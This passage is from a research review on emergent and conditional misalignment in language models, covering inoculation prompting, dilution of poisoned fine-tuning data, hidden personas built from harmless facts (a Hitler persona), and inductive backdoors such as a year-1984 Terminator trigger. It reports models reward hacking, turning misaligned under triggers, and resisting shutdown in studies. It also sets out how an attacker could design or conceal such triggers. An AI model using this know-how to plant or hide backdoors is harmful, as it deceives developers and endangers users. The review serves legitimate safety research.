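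Part of the disagreement seems to come from how the groups tested their models. Grant and colleagues found that neutral and random prompts left at least 95% of the malicious behaviour in place when the models were tested with the same system prompt used in training. When they switched to another bland system prompt for the test, the score of the model trained with inoculation prompts fell from about 32 to 1, while the unprotected model's fell by only 7 points. So some of the protection depended on a difference between the training and test contexts. Riché and his co-author also found, in several experiments, that switching between two bland system prompts reduced emergent misalignment even without inoculation.

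Grant and colleagues also trained on malicious answers written entirely in capitals to see what a prompt blocks besides the trait it asks for. The table shows how much of each trait remained, as a percentage of the level learned in training without an added prompt. The last two columns use settings modelled on those of Tan and colleagues.

| Single prompt used in training | Malice | Capitals | Malice, Tan's settings | Capitals, Tan's settings |
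|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for malice | 2% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| Asks for capitals | 18% | 2% | 79% | 1% |
| Neutral instruction | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Random fact | 96% | 101% | 100% | 101% |

Neither explanation predicts the whole table. If the prompt acted purely as a gate, the random fact would have worked, but it had no effect. Yet under the researchers' own settings, a prompt that asked only for capitals removed most of the malice, which it had not mentioned. Riché and his co-author suggest that the prompt's meaning helps start the gate, which would explain both results. A relevant prompt may help the model start linking the trait to the prompt, and once that link exists, the model attributes other features of the data to the prompt as well.

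Using several prompts weakens both the gate and the protection. Without inoculation, the model's malice score was 92. Grant and colleagues reduced it to 2 with one fixed prompt, to 32 by picking at random from three, and to 76 by picking from ten. However, the three-prompt version was more selective and let through about half of the capitals. At least with these settings, a developer who wants near-total suppression has to accept a stronger gate.

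*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides the best evidence that something other than a gate is involved. Part of the protection persisted even when the inoculation prompt was present at the test, whereas a gate would have let the full misalignment through. Relevant prompts also beat placebos. Real inoculation therefore seems to occur, but usually with some conditionalization, and the proportions vary with the model, the number of prompts and the training settings.

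An attacker can still use the part of the trait that becomes conditional on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that later prompts resembling the inoculation prompt can bring the misalignment back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revive more of it put the model in an internal state closer to its state during training. Newer variants of inoculation prompting, such as the one in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), try to make the misalignment harder to bring back.

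An attacker who writes the training examples can also build such a gate on purpose, without the clean examples that the sleeper-agent recipe pairs with triggered bad ones. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on harmful examples that all contained a trigger, with no clean data. The models gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time without the trigger and 12.2 to 22.8% with it. The effect persisted when the trigger was reworded, so a gate can depend on the trigger's meaning, not just its wording. That weakens one argument for reframing, because a prompt whose meaning matters may still be a gate.

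## Conditional misalignment: the containing prompt becomes a trigger

Conditional misalignment is misalignment that appears when a prompt contains cues from training, but not on the ordinary questions a developer would probably use to test a model fine-tuned on flawed data. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues looked for it after three common measures against emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and giving the bad data an innocent frame. In most experiments, they asked each model eight questions, with and without a cue from the training data, and took 100 answers to each version. All three measures could bring misalignment close to zero on the ordinary questions. With the cue, it ranged from under half a percent of answers to more than 40%, depending on the measure and the model.

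### Mixing bad data with good

In the simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and matched the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry. The researchers left recipes out of these counts, so the model had learned a broad disposition that showed only when the subject was the sea. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

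A second experiment mixed the insecure code with unrelated, helpful answers to everyday requests. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. On ordinary questions without the cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. With the cue, the rate was 25.0%, and it fell only to 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the data. For GPT-4.1, the same reduction lowered the rate with the cue from 43.3% to 31.2%. Before this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the cue. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, behaved similarly, including after training on bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

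Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can lower the loss in two ways, by changing the model's general tendencies or by changing what it does in a particular context. A general change fits the data well if all of it is bad. But if most of the data is good, a general change raises the loss on the good examples, so training favours a change tied to whatever distinguishes the bad ones.

### Why dilution matters to a poisoner

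In practice, poisoned examples nearly always reach the model mixed with clean data. The recipe experiment suggests that any feature that sets the poisoned examples apart, such as a topic, a template or one data supplier's formatting habits, can become a trigger. An attacker may therefore get a trigger without designing one, unlike the builders of a sleeper agent. Such differences are common because developers assemble fine-tuning data from many teams and outside suppliers.

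An attacker can't control which cue becomes an accidental trigger. If the cue is common, the developer will find the behaviour in testing, and if it is rare, the behaviour may never appear in use. The doses in these experiments were also large. The smallest share of insecure code that Dubiński and colleagues highlight is 5%, far more than an outsider could hope to contribute to a large training set.

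Clean data can help produce a bad disposition as well as confine it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned examples did almost nothing until the researchers added clean ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 970 examples. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt that set passing the grading script as the only goal. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

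When every example was poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untouched model. When only a fifth were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, that same model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, about the same as before training. A developer who tested the suspicious batch by training a model on it alone would have found very little evidence that it was dangerous.

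The likely reason is that the poisoned examples don't show what the trait depends on. The task and the trigger always appear together in them, so the model can attach the trait to the task, which later conversations rarely include. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears in a conversation containing the trigger is

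*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*(poisoned) + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*(clean)))

The two *n*'s are the numbers of examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises *L* to 76% if they closely match the poisoned ones, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated.

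In an experiment of that size, the poisoned examples were number lists from a teacher instructed to answer in German. The student's rate of German answers to the trigger rose from 0% to 72% as the researchers added clean lists. The formula's constants are illustrative, so the close match doesn't test it, but it does predict the general pattern, including that unrelated clean data strengthens the trigger less. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with matched clean data, 9.7% with general instructions instead, and 6.0% with school maths problems.

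So dilution helps a poisoner only if the clean data resembles the poison and there is enough poison, about 500 examples in one version of the German experiment. When the researchers spread the poison so thinly that an average training batch held less than one poisoned example, the effect weakened again. They tested only small models, but their results undermine the assumption that a dataset is safe to include if training on it alone does no harm.

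### Good data afterwards

Training on good data after the bad data reduced conditional misalignment much more than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. With the Python cue, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without the cue. Almost all of these answers came from two of the eight questions. The conditional behaviour survived, but it was so rare that an attacker could hardly rely on it.

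How much misalignment survives later training may depend on what that training covers. In Anthropic's production experiments, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the reward-hacking models safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent. The safety training hadn't included such tasks, and no attacker had planted a trigger in them.

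### When the innocent frame is the cue

The teaching requests in the educational version of the insecure-code data had seemed to prevent broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on this data. The models almost never gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked the usual questions plainly, but did so 7.1% of the time when the questions came inside a similar request for class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases, so the request alone didn't cause the misalignment. The misalignment appeared even though this request ruled out intentional errors, which the training requests had asked for.

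This result depends on the model. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers to the wrapped questions only 0.3% of the time. That rate is too low to count as a backdoor, and nobody has explained the difference.

Inoculation prompting left stronger triggers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant. The models then became misaligned under several prompts unrelated to malice, such as an instruction to seek the truth, and especially under an instruction not to worry about offending people. The highest misalignment rate was about 31%. These prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

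In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found similar triggers in two Qwen models. A test prompt could bring back the unwanted trait if it negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure with different content, shared a keyword with it, or only mentioned the same field of work. For example, a model trained on reckless sports advice could become misaligned under an instruction *not* to give dangerous advice. *Don't Inoculate Everything* offers a plausible reason. If every training example carries the same prompt, no example shows where the behaviour should stop, so its limits depend on how the model generalises.

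### A persona behind two conditions

One dataset mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 whose harmless personal details add up to a portrait of Adolf Hitler. Those 90 all include an unusual formatting instruction. GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question included the formatting instruction, so the instruction was already a trigger before any inoculation.

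Dubiński and colleagues retrained the model with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. When they tested it without that prompt, the model almost never called itself Hitler in nine of ten runs, even with the formatting instruction. When they put the system prompt back, it did so close to 100% of the time. The behaviour was now stronger and better hidden, and it needed both the system prompt and the formatting instruction instead of the formatting instruction alone.

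Some other prompts also triggered the persona, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning. A prompt to be funny when role-playing had no effect on some inoculated models and produced the persona 90% of the time in others. But it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in uninoculated models, so inoculation didn't create all of its effect. The original inoculation prompt is clearer evidence because it reduced the rate to zero in uninoculated models, so the near-100% rate in inoculated ones must come from training with it.

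The same models changed much less on questions about general misalignment. They gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the prompt was added back. A second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, also produced a narrower trigger. Close paraphrases could bring the persona back, but removing just "well-known" stopped the trigger from working. Dubiński and colleagues present the two prompts as examples of what can happen, and two aren't enough to establish which outcome is typical.

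### The model's own answers and written reasoning

Most of these experiments trained a model on answers that another model had written, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. To test whether this difference matters, Dubiński and colleagues had models answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt. They then fine-tuned each model on either its own wrong answers or another model's, with the prompt still in place.

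| Model trained | Misaligned after another model's answers | Misaligned after its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

These rates are for the original inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1 had a shorter prompt than the other two models, so its row isn't strictly comparable with theirs. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 also stopped showing the behavior under similar and opposite prompts. In the educational version of the insecure-code experiment, its misalignment under a classroom request fell from 8.0% to zero.

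Training on a model's own answers probably helps because the prompt already makes them likely. In a further experiment that supports this, researchers sorted wrong answers from five models into five sets by their probability under the model being trained. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable set, 8.7% after the fourth, and 7.4% after the least probable. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 2.7% after the first set to 15.8% after the fourth. So even Qwen3-32B benefits when the answers are probable enough, though using its own answers didn't ensure that.

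An attacker usually supplies text that the victim's model didn't write. These experiments involved no attacker, but if the pattern holds for poisoned data, such text would tend to leave a stronger trigger.

Including written reasoning in the training data also cut DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment, from 18.4% to 3.1%. But training on the same answers with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the reasoning text. Qwen3-32B again showed no benefit, with a rate of 17.0%.

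These two features of Anthropic's production training may help explain why inoculation reduced misalignment there by 75 to 90%. But MacDiarmid and colleagues measured this reduction without the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues only approximated reinforcement learning, so we don't yet know how strong a trigger the full process leaves.

### Subtracting what the prompt does anyway

A model that misbehaves when given its inoculation prompt again may only be following instructions. An experiment from August 2026 shows how misleading the raw rate of misbehavior can be. The experimenter fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using as the prompt either the malicious-assistant prompt or one of three neutral facts, such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes. The model without fine-tuning then answered the same questions under the same prompts.

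| Prompt used in training | Prompt used in the test | Trained model | Untouched model | Attacker's gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious assistant | The same | 36.8% | 39.7% | −2.9 |
| Malicious assistant | Opposite meaning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Neutral facts | The mosquito fact | 22.6% | 0.2% | 22.4 |
| Neutral facts | Opposite of that fact | 22.9% | 0.0% | 22.9 |

The gain is the difference between the two rates, the added effect from the first section. The malicious prompt restores what looks like a hidden disposition but gives the attacker nothing new. Of the two, only the neutral fact is a real backdoor, although its raw rate is lower.

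That backdoor was also easy to trigger. Four short facts that had not appeared in training, on subjects such as pianos and the planet Venus, produced misaligned answers 17.3% to 23.8% of the time. The untouched model gave none. An instruction to use complete sentences had almost no effect, so the model may have learned to respond to statements of fact in the system prompt, though this is a guess based on only one instruction. If it is right, an attacker might not need access to the prompt, since companies often put facts about the date, the customer or the product there.

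The neutral-fact model's misalignment wasn't well hidden, though. Without a system prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time on the standard eight questions, but 14.3% of the time on a broader set of 41 questions unrelated to medicine. A developer who used only the eight questions would have missed the problem. On the broader set, the untouched model's rate was 3.7%, and the rate for the model inoculated with the malicious prompt was 3.6%.

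A direction in the models' internal activity separates the misaligned model from the untouched one. Removing this direction from the misaligned model cut its misalignment from 24.9% to 3.9%. Measured along the same direction, the inoculated models looked harmless without their training prompts. With the prompts restored, they were about halfway between a model trained on correct medical advice and the misaligned model. The malicious and neutral prompts gave nearly the same result.

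This suggests that inoculation suspended much of the internal change instead of preventing it. But the measure is imprecise because the direction partly reflects ordinary medical training. Even the model trained on correct advice moved 61% of the way from the untouched model to the misaligned one. The comparison with the untouched model is easier to interpret.

These results all come from one model, one dataset and one fine-tuning method. The 39.7% baseline, in particular, is specific to Qwen2.5-14B. A model better trained to refuse might ignore the malicious prompt before fine-tuning and follow it afterwards, and the same prompt would then give an attacker a real gain.

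The same subtraction gives smaller gains in the other experiments. The educational GPT-4.1 gains about 7 points over the secure-code models. For the diluted reward-hacking data, the gain is 15.7 − 4.3 = 11.4 points. Clarke and colleagues reported each run at its worst point in training, which raises the rate a little. Models trained only on clean data reached 5.4% by the same method, and the gain over that baseline is 10.3 points.

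If a model trained on bad data with framing misbehaves more than the untouched model, the data alone may be responsible. In the trivia experiment with graded answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained without the inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 17.9 to 24.9% of the time when the researchers tested them with that prompt. The inoculated models never exceeded 8.7%. Framing therefore weakened the behaviour in this experiment, even with the cue present, although it strengthened the behaviour in the Hitler experiment. Framing more consistently helps an attacker conceal the behaviour, since it lowers the rate on ordinary questions.

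### Predicting which prompts are triggers

A developer who wants to test for leftover triggers can't try every prompt, and resemblance to the inoculation prompt isn't a very good guide to which ones to try. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compares resemblance with a measure taken inside the model. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, again with the malicious prompt, and then tried 18 system prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer and compared it with the model's average state on the training examples.

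The rank correlation between this internal similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion one (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). Similarity between the texts of the prompts gave lower correlations, 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was much larger when the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 for internal similarity and slightly negative ones for text similarity. A prompt to speak like a town crier doesn't look much like an instruction to use capitals, but a model may represent the two similarly.

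These correlations don't show that the internal state causes the behaviour. They also use the raw rate of misalignment in the inoculated models, without subtracting the untouched model's rate. In the smaller model, the malicious prompt raised misalignment from 1.2% to 48.1%, and the August experiment suggests that much of a rise like this could be ordinary obedience. The measure may therefore detect harmful instructions as well as hidden triggers. It could still help a developer decide which prompts to test first. An attacker could use it the same way on an open model, but would need to know or guess the training prompt.

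### Three ways to attack through a frame

In the simplest attack, the attacker writes the frame. An outside supplier of fine-tuning data, the kind of attacker that *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) considers, could add the same prompt or stated purpose to every bad example and rely on the rest of the dataset to keep the behaviour from appearing without that frame.

Clarke and colleagues come closest to testing this with their diluted reward-hacking data. A system prompt that only resembled the original also partly worked, producing 9.5% misaligned answers compared with 5.0% in the untouched model. But a fifth of the data was poisoned, they chose clean data that matched it, and they did not try to get the examples past a reviewer. They also didn't repeat the test with an arbitrary marker in place of the inoculation prompt, so there is no evidence that a meaningful frame works better than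 an ordinary trigger.

An attacker can instead look for a trigger that the developer's own frame has created. If the developer's data is already flawed, the attacker doesn't need to poison it. Researchers have tested this attack far more than the other two and have found triggers in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and several Qwen models. However, they knew the training prompt in every case, and an outsider might not.

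Most of these triggers were in the system prompt, which the operator of a product usually writes. An attacker who controls the system prompt gains from a leftover trigger only where a direct request fails. The greater danger may be that an operator includes a harmless-looking trigger by accident. A developer who knows the inoculation prompt can train against it. Gautam and Shah (2026) did this with some success in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*.

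An attacker could also design poisoned data around a frame they expect the developer to use. This is plausible because Anthropic has said publicly that it uses inoculation in training Claude. Clarke and colleagues warn that adding an inoculation prompt to bad examples but not to similar good ones creates the contrast that strengthens a trigger. An attacker might try to exploit this by supplying examples that the developer will recognize as bad and inoculate.

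There appears to be no direct test of such an attack. In the closest experiment, Tan and colleagues inoculated against an unknown trigger, but the poison was fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could change it in response to the defence. An attacker who expected a developer to use inoculation prompting would also have reason to choose a trait that a prompt can't reliably bring out in the original model. Riché and colleagues tested three such traits, including hate speech in a model trained to refuse it, and inoculation prompting was among the least effective of the methods they compared.

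## Harmless facts that add up to a hidden persona

Most of the attacks described so far need something bad in the training data, such as vulnerable code, poisonous recipes or reckless medical advice, so a filter that caught every bad example would stop them. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that a dataset can change a model's character even when every example is harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short answers that only a particular kind of speaker would give, and the model took on much of the rest of that speaker's character. No example describes the speaker, so the frame exists only as a pattern across the whole dataset.

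### Birds, cities and dishes

The simplest dataset has 208 examples, each of which asks for a species of bird and answers with a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. Clarke and colleagues, who reused the list, say the names come from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). After three passes through this data, GPT-4.1 behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. It said the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

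The researchers call this weird generalization, where a model learns an unusual behaviour from a very narrow set of examples and extends it far beyond them. They regard emergent misalignment as one case of it.

Two other datasets worked in a similar way. One used the old German names of cities now in Poland or the Czech Republic, and the model then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, a 2026 paper on auditing, describes a related model that learned only to answer numbers with city names such as Danzig. It then brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history without being asked.

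The other dataset trained the model to name only Israeli foods when a user asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Its internal features related to Israel in general had become more active, but those related to Israeli food had not. Of the three datasets, this one is closest to what a propagandist might want, because a reviewer checking a list of dishes has little reason to test the model's politics.

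### Ninety facts about one man

Betley and colleagues also built the Hitler dataset that Dubiński and colleagues later used to test inoculation. It contains 90 harmless answers about things like his favourite music (Wagner), none of which identifies him by itself. After fine-tuning on these answers alone, GPT-4.1 adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues describe this as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts from separate training examples without ever seeing them together in one prompt.

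A model that always behaves like Hitler would fail the first round of testing. To prevent this, the researchers added the distinctive formatting and the 3,000 ordinary examples, which made up about 97% of the training data. The resulting model behaved like Hitler only when the formatting was present.

In later experiments, reported in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts alone. With no cue, the model identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five. When they tagged the facts and added ordinary answers, the rate was 60% with the tag present. Dubiński and colleagues measured 31% before inoculation hid the persona behind a second condition. Both rates are well below 99%. The two groups' tests differed, but concealing the persona probably weakens it somewhat.

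The facts can also produce the persona without any training. Berczi and colleagues put them in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and asked it who it was. Llama began to adopt the persona at around six facts and did so nearly every time by 15. GPT-4.1's adoption rate levelled off at about 90%. Llama's average alignment score on 38 broader questions also fell, from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

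Poisoning therefore adds a much shorter cue that doesn't mention Hitler's life. It could be a formatting instruction that an innocent user might type.

A reader who tried the same thing with Llama objected that this looked like role-play, since the model's replies sometimes included remarks that the user seemed to be piecing together somebody's profile. Berczi and colleagues agreed that personas induced by a prompt are largely role-play. Their early experiments suggest that models fine-tuned on the facts are less often knowingly role-playing, but they haven't settled what separates role-play from a disposition.

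### Triggers that never appear in training

The formatting trigger is still visible in the training data. Betley and colleagues also built inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour it produces, though neither appears in the data.

The researchers' main example uses the Terminator, the machine played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. In the first film, set in 1984, it is programmed to kill. In the later films, he plays one programmed to protect people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on goals that fit the good version. When they then told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the bad version, the opposite of what it had learned in training. GPT-4.1 presumably already knew the films, so the training examples only had to identify the character.

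The sleeper agents also responded to a year, but their training data paired that year with vulnerable code, whereas a reviewer of this data would find only benevolent goals. The trigger is less convenient for the attacker, though, because a system prompt may well include the current date but is unlikely to give the year as 1984.

Prompting can produce this switch too. When Berczi and colleagues put a single example from the Terminator dataset in GPT-4.1's prompt and set the year to 1984, about 44% of its answers were evil. With more examples, the rate levelled off at 70 to 79%. With the year set to 1995, when the second film's Terminator is a protector, the rate stayed between 2 and 8%. GPT-4.1 could therefore make the switch before any fine-tuning if something in the context suggested the character, and fine-tuning removes the need for that suggestion.

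For the second inductive backdoor, the researchers trained the model to act like different US presidents in response to strings of digits. Most of the digits were random, but two in a fixed position gave the president's number, so a string with 16 in that position stood for Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of training and tested whether the model would act like them when it saw their numbers.

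Some training runs succeeded and others failed, although they differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no matching change. The researchers compare this to grokking, in which a network that already fits its training data suddenly begins to generalize.

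A developer who watched only the loss would have missed the moment when the backdoor formed. But the failed runs are a problem for some attackers. Someone who publishes a checkpoint can repeat the training until it works, but someone who slips data into another company's training set gets whatever seed the company uses. The dataset is also more suspicious than the Terminator one, since it contains many odd strings of digits, each paired with a change of character. It leaves out only the particular strings and presidents used in the test.

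*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (October 2026) studied an intermediate kind of trigger. It openly trained models to insert vulnerabilities when they appeared to be working alongside other AI agents, then tested them on five kinds of evidence of other agents' presence that were missing from the training data. A model trained on a broad range of evidence inserted vulnerabilities 97.6% of the time according to one automatic checker and 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrow range did so only 18.5% of the time. The broad dataset was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Still, the trigger had become closer to a concept than a phrase, and a defender who removed every known phrase could leave it working.

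### Why the model learns a century instead of a list of birds

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result by asking which assistant would be most likely to have given the training answers. Let *D* be those answers, *M* the existing modern assistant, and *H* an assistant with a 19th-century persona on every subject. Bayes' rule gives

P(*H* | *D*) / P(*M* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *H*) / P(*D* | *M*)] × [P(*H*) / P(*M*)]

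The odds in favour of the 19th-century assistant after training are the odds before training multiplied by a likelihood ratio, as in the inference account of emergent misalignment. The ratio is very large because a modern assistant would hardly ever answer only with obsolete bird names. If each answer were a hundred times more likely under *H*, five answers would multiply the odds by ten billion.

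But this comparison leaves out a third assistant, *B*, which has a 19th-century persona when asked about birds and is modern otherwise. It makes the training answers exactly as likely as *H* does. The likelihoods therefore cancel:

P(*H* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = P(*H*) / P(*B*)

More bird names can't separate these two assistants, so the result depends on the prior, meaning how probable each assistant was before the model saw the data. The researchers suggest that *H* has the higher prior because GPT-4.1's pretraining text includes many 19th-century speakers and none who talk like one only when naming birds. Fine-tuning on 208 examples also changes the model only slightly, so the fine-tuning probably has to rely on representations the model already has.

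Owain Evans, who led the work, made the same argument about emergent misalignment in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that an assistant that is malicious about Python code but ethical about everything else would have a very strange personality that pretraining text wouldn't contain, so training more easily produces a generally bad assistant.

This idea has some independent support. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on malicious medical advice and found that narrow misalignment required a larger overall change to the parameters than broad misalignment did for the same training performance. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a 2026 paper on political generalization, cites further work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the broad persona is the easier solution. Betley and colleagues propose the same measurement for the bird names but didn't make it.

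The formula also explains why ordinary data can confine a persona to a trigger. Let *F* be an assistant that becomes Hitler only when the special formatting is present. The 90 facts are equally likely under *F* and under an assistant that is always Hitler, and *F* probably has a lower prior because it is more complicated. But the 3,000 ordinary answers are far more likely under *F*, and this outweighs the difference in priors. This argument restates Dubiński and colleagues' explanation of conditional misalignment in Bayesian terms.

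Berczi and colleagues tested this account by adding evidence against the persona to the prompt, such as an answer in which the assistant says it is an AI with no physical form. In the model trained on the 90 facts alone, the added evidence recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two training passes but only 14% after five. This drop is expected if training raises the prior and the prompt has to overcome it.

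With the tagged model, evidence cut the persona's rate from 60% to zero only when it carried the tag. After the same kind of evidence without the tag, the rate rose to 72%. Each rate seems to come from about 100 answers, so the rise could be partly chance, but the untagged evidence clearly didn't help. A system prompt that reminds the model it is an AI might therefore have no effect on a persona that a trigger activates.

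### What the formula leaves open

Under the formula, the model will favour the most probable assistant that fits the data. To apply this to a new dataset, a developer would need to list the candidate assistants and know the prior probability the model assigns to each, but nobody can look up these priors. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that they are explaining results they already have, and think a general predictive theory may be hard to find.

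The prompting results show how easily the account can be adjusted to fit any result. Putting up to 90 bird names, German cities or Israeli dishes in the prompt produced essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on the same datasets did. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the prompts failed because these facts don't point to a coherent character that is common in pretraining text. Yet the explanation of the bird experiment relies on 19th-century speakers being common there. The two explanations may be compatible, since evidence can be weighted differently in a prompt than in training, but the formula didn't predict which datasets would work in a prompt.

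It also has no term for the training method, which can matter a great deal. Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael before each request for an archaic bird name and other people's names before requests for current bird names. With the usual optimizer, Qwen3-8B learned to use the 19th-century persona mainly after the name Michael. With a simpler optimizer, it learned to use the persona regardless of the name.

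Some critics think this kind of generalization is less mysterious than it sounds. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, an August 2026 paper, measured how close each test question was to the training questions in the original model's internal activity. Models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice tended to give more misaligned answers to the closer questions. In models without this fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07). The paper used the model layer with the strongest correlation, which makes the method look a little better than it is. More importantly, knowing which questions a dataset will affect doesn't tell us how the answers will change. For example, a list of birds might be close to other questions about nature, but that wouldn't suggest that the model will start talking about the telegraph.

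Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, can predict the size of an effect once somebody knows what it is. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. For each pair of subjects, the rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

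Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and α and β are constants fitted to earlier runs. The same line fit most of the models. For a model left out of the fit, the line typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. A developer could use this to estimate how far a known fault will spread, but for a hidden persona, the developer would first have to think of measuring it.

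### Would anyone notice the data?

Betley and colleagues say in their abstract only that filtering out suspicious data may not be enough to stop such attacks, but they go further in their discussion. A commenter on Schneier (2026), *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, a post on a widely read security blog, quotes a passage in which they write that attempts to filter out malicious examples or identify backdoors "would likely fail". They argue this without having tested any filters or other defences. They also acknowledge that they didn't try to get their data through a realistic pipeline.

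The argument holds for a filter that reads one example at a time, because a fondness for Wagner is no reason to reject an example. It is much weaker for a reviewer who sees many examples together. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) remark in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that an auditor would immediately flag a bare list of bird names. Llama started answering as Hitler when a prompt included only about six of the facts about him, so a model auditing the data could probably identify him too.

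Dilution makes the facts harder to spot, since a random sample of 100 examples from the mixed dataset would contain only about three of them. However, all 90 share the unusual format that hides the persona from testers, so an auditor who sorted the examples by format before reading them would find the whole biography together. An attacker could choose a less conspicuous feature than this format, but it would still have to be distinctive enough for the model to learn.

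Ye and colleagues tested how well readers can predict side effects from less obvious data. They assembled thousands of small datasets that look like ordinary training material but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, in models trained on them. On 64 of these, which varied in subtlety, machine-learning researchers picked the right behaviour 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A frontier model scored 86%. But developers reviewing real data don't get a short list of behaviours to choose from, so both figures probably overstate how well a real review would do.

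Ye and colleagues selected the datasets using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of them also worked on models of other families and sizes. An attacker may therefore not need access to the victim's model to find data with a useful side effect. A similar accident happened with a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. A dataset meant to teach it business skills made it more dishonest. The data had looked ordinary, and Anthropic traced the problem to it only after deployment.

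Another objection, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites from Minder and colleagues (2026), is that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. They recommend mixing in benign data. The Hitler persona still appeared when 97% of the training data was ordinary, which partly answers the objection. The bird-name results are more complicated, because the original effect was much weaker in an open model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

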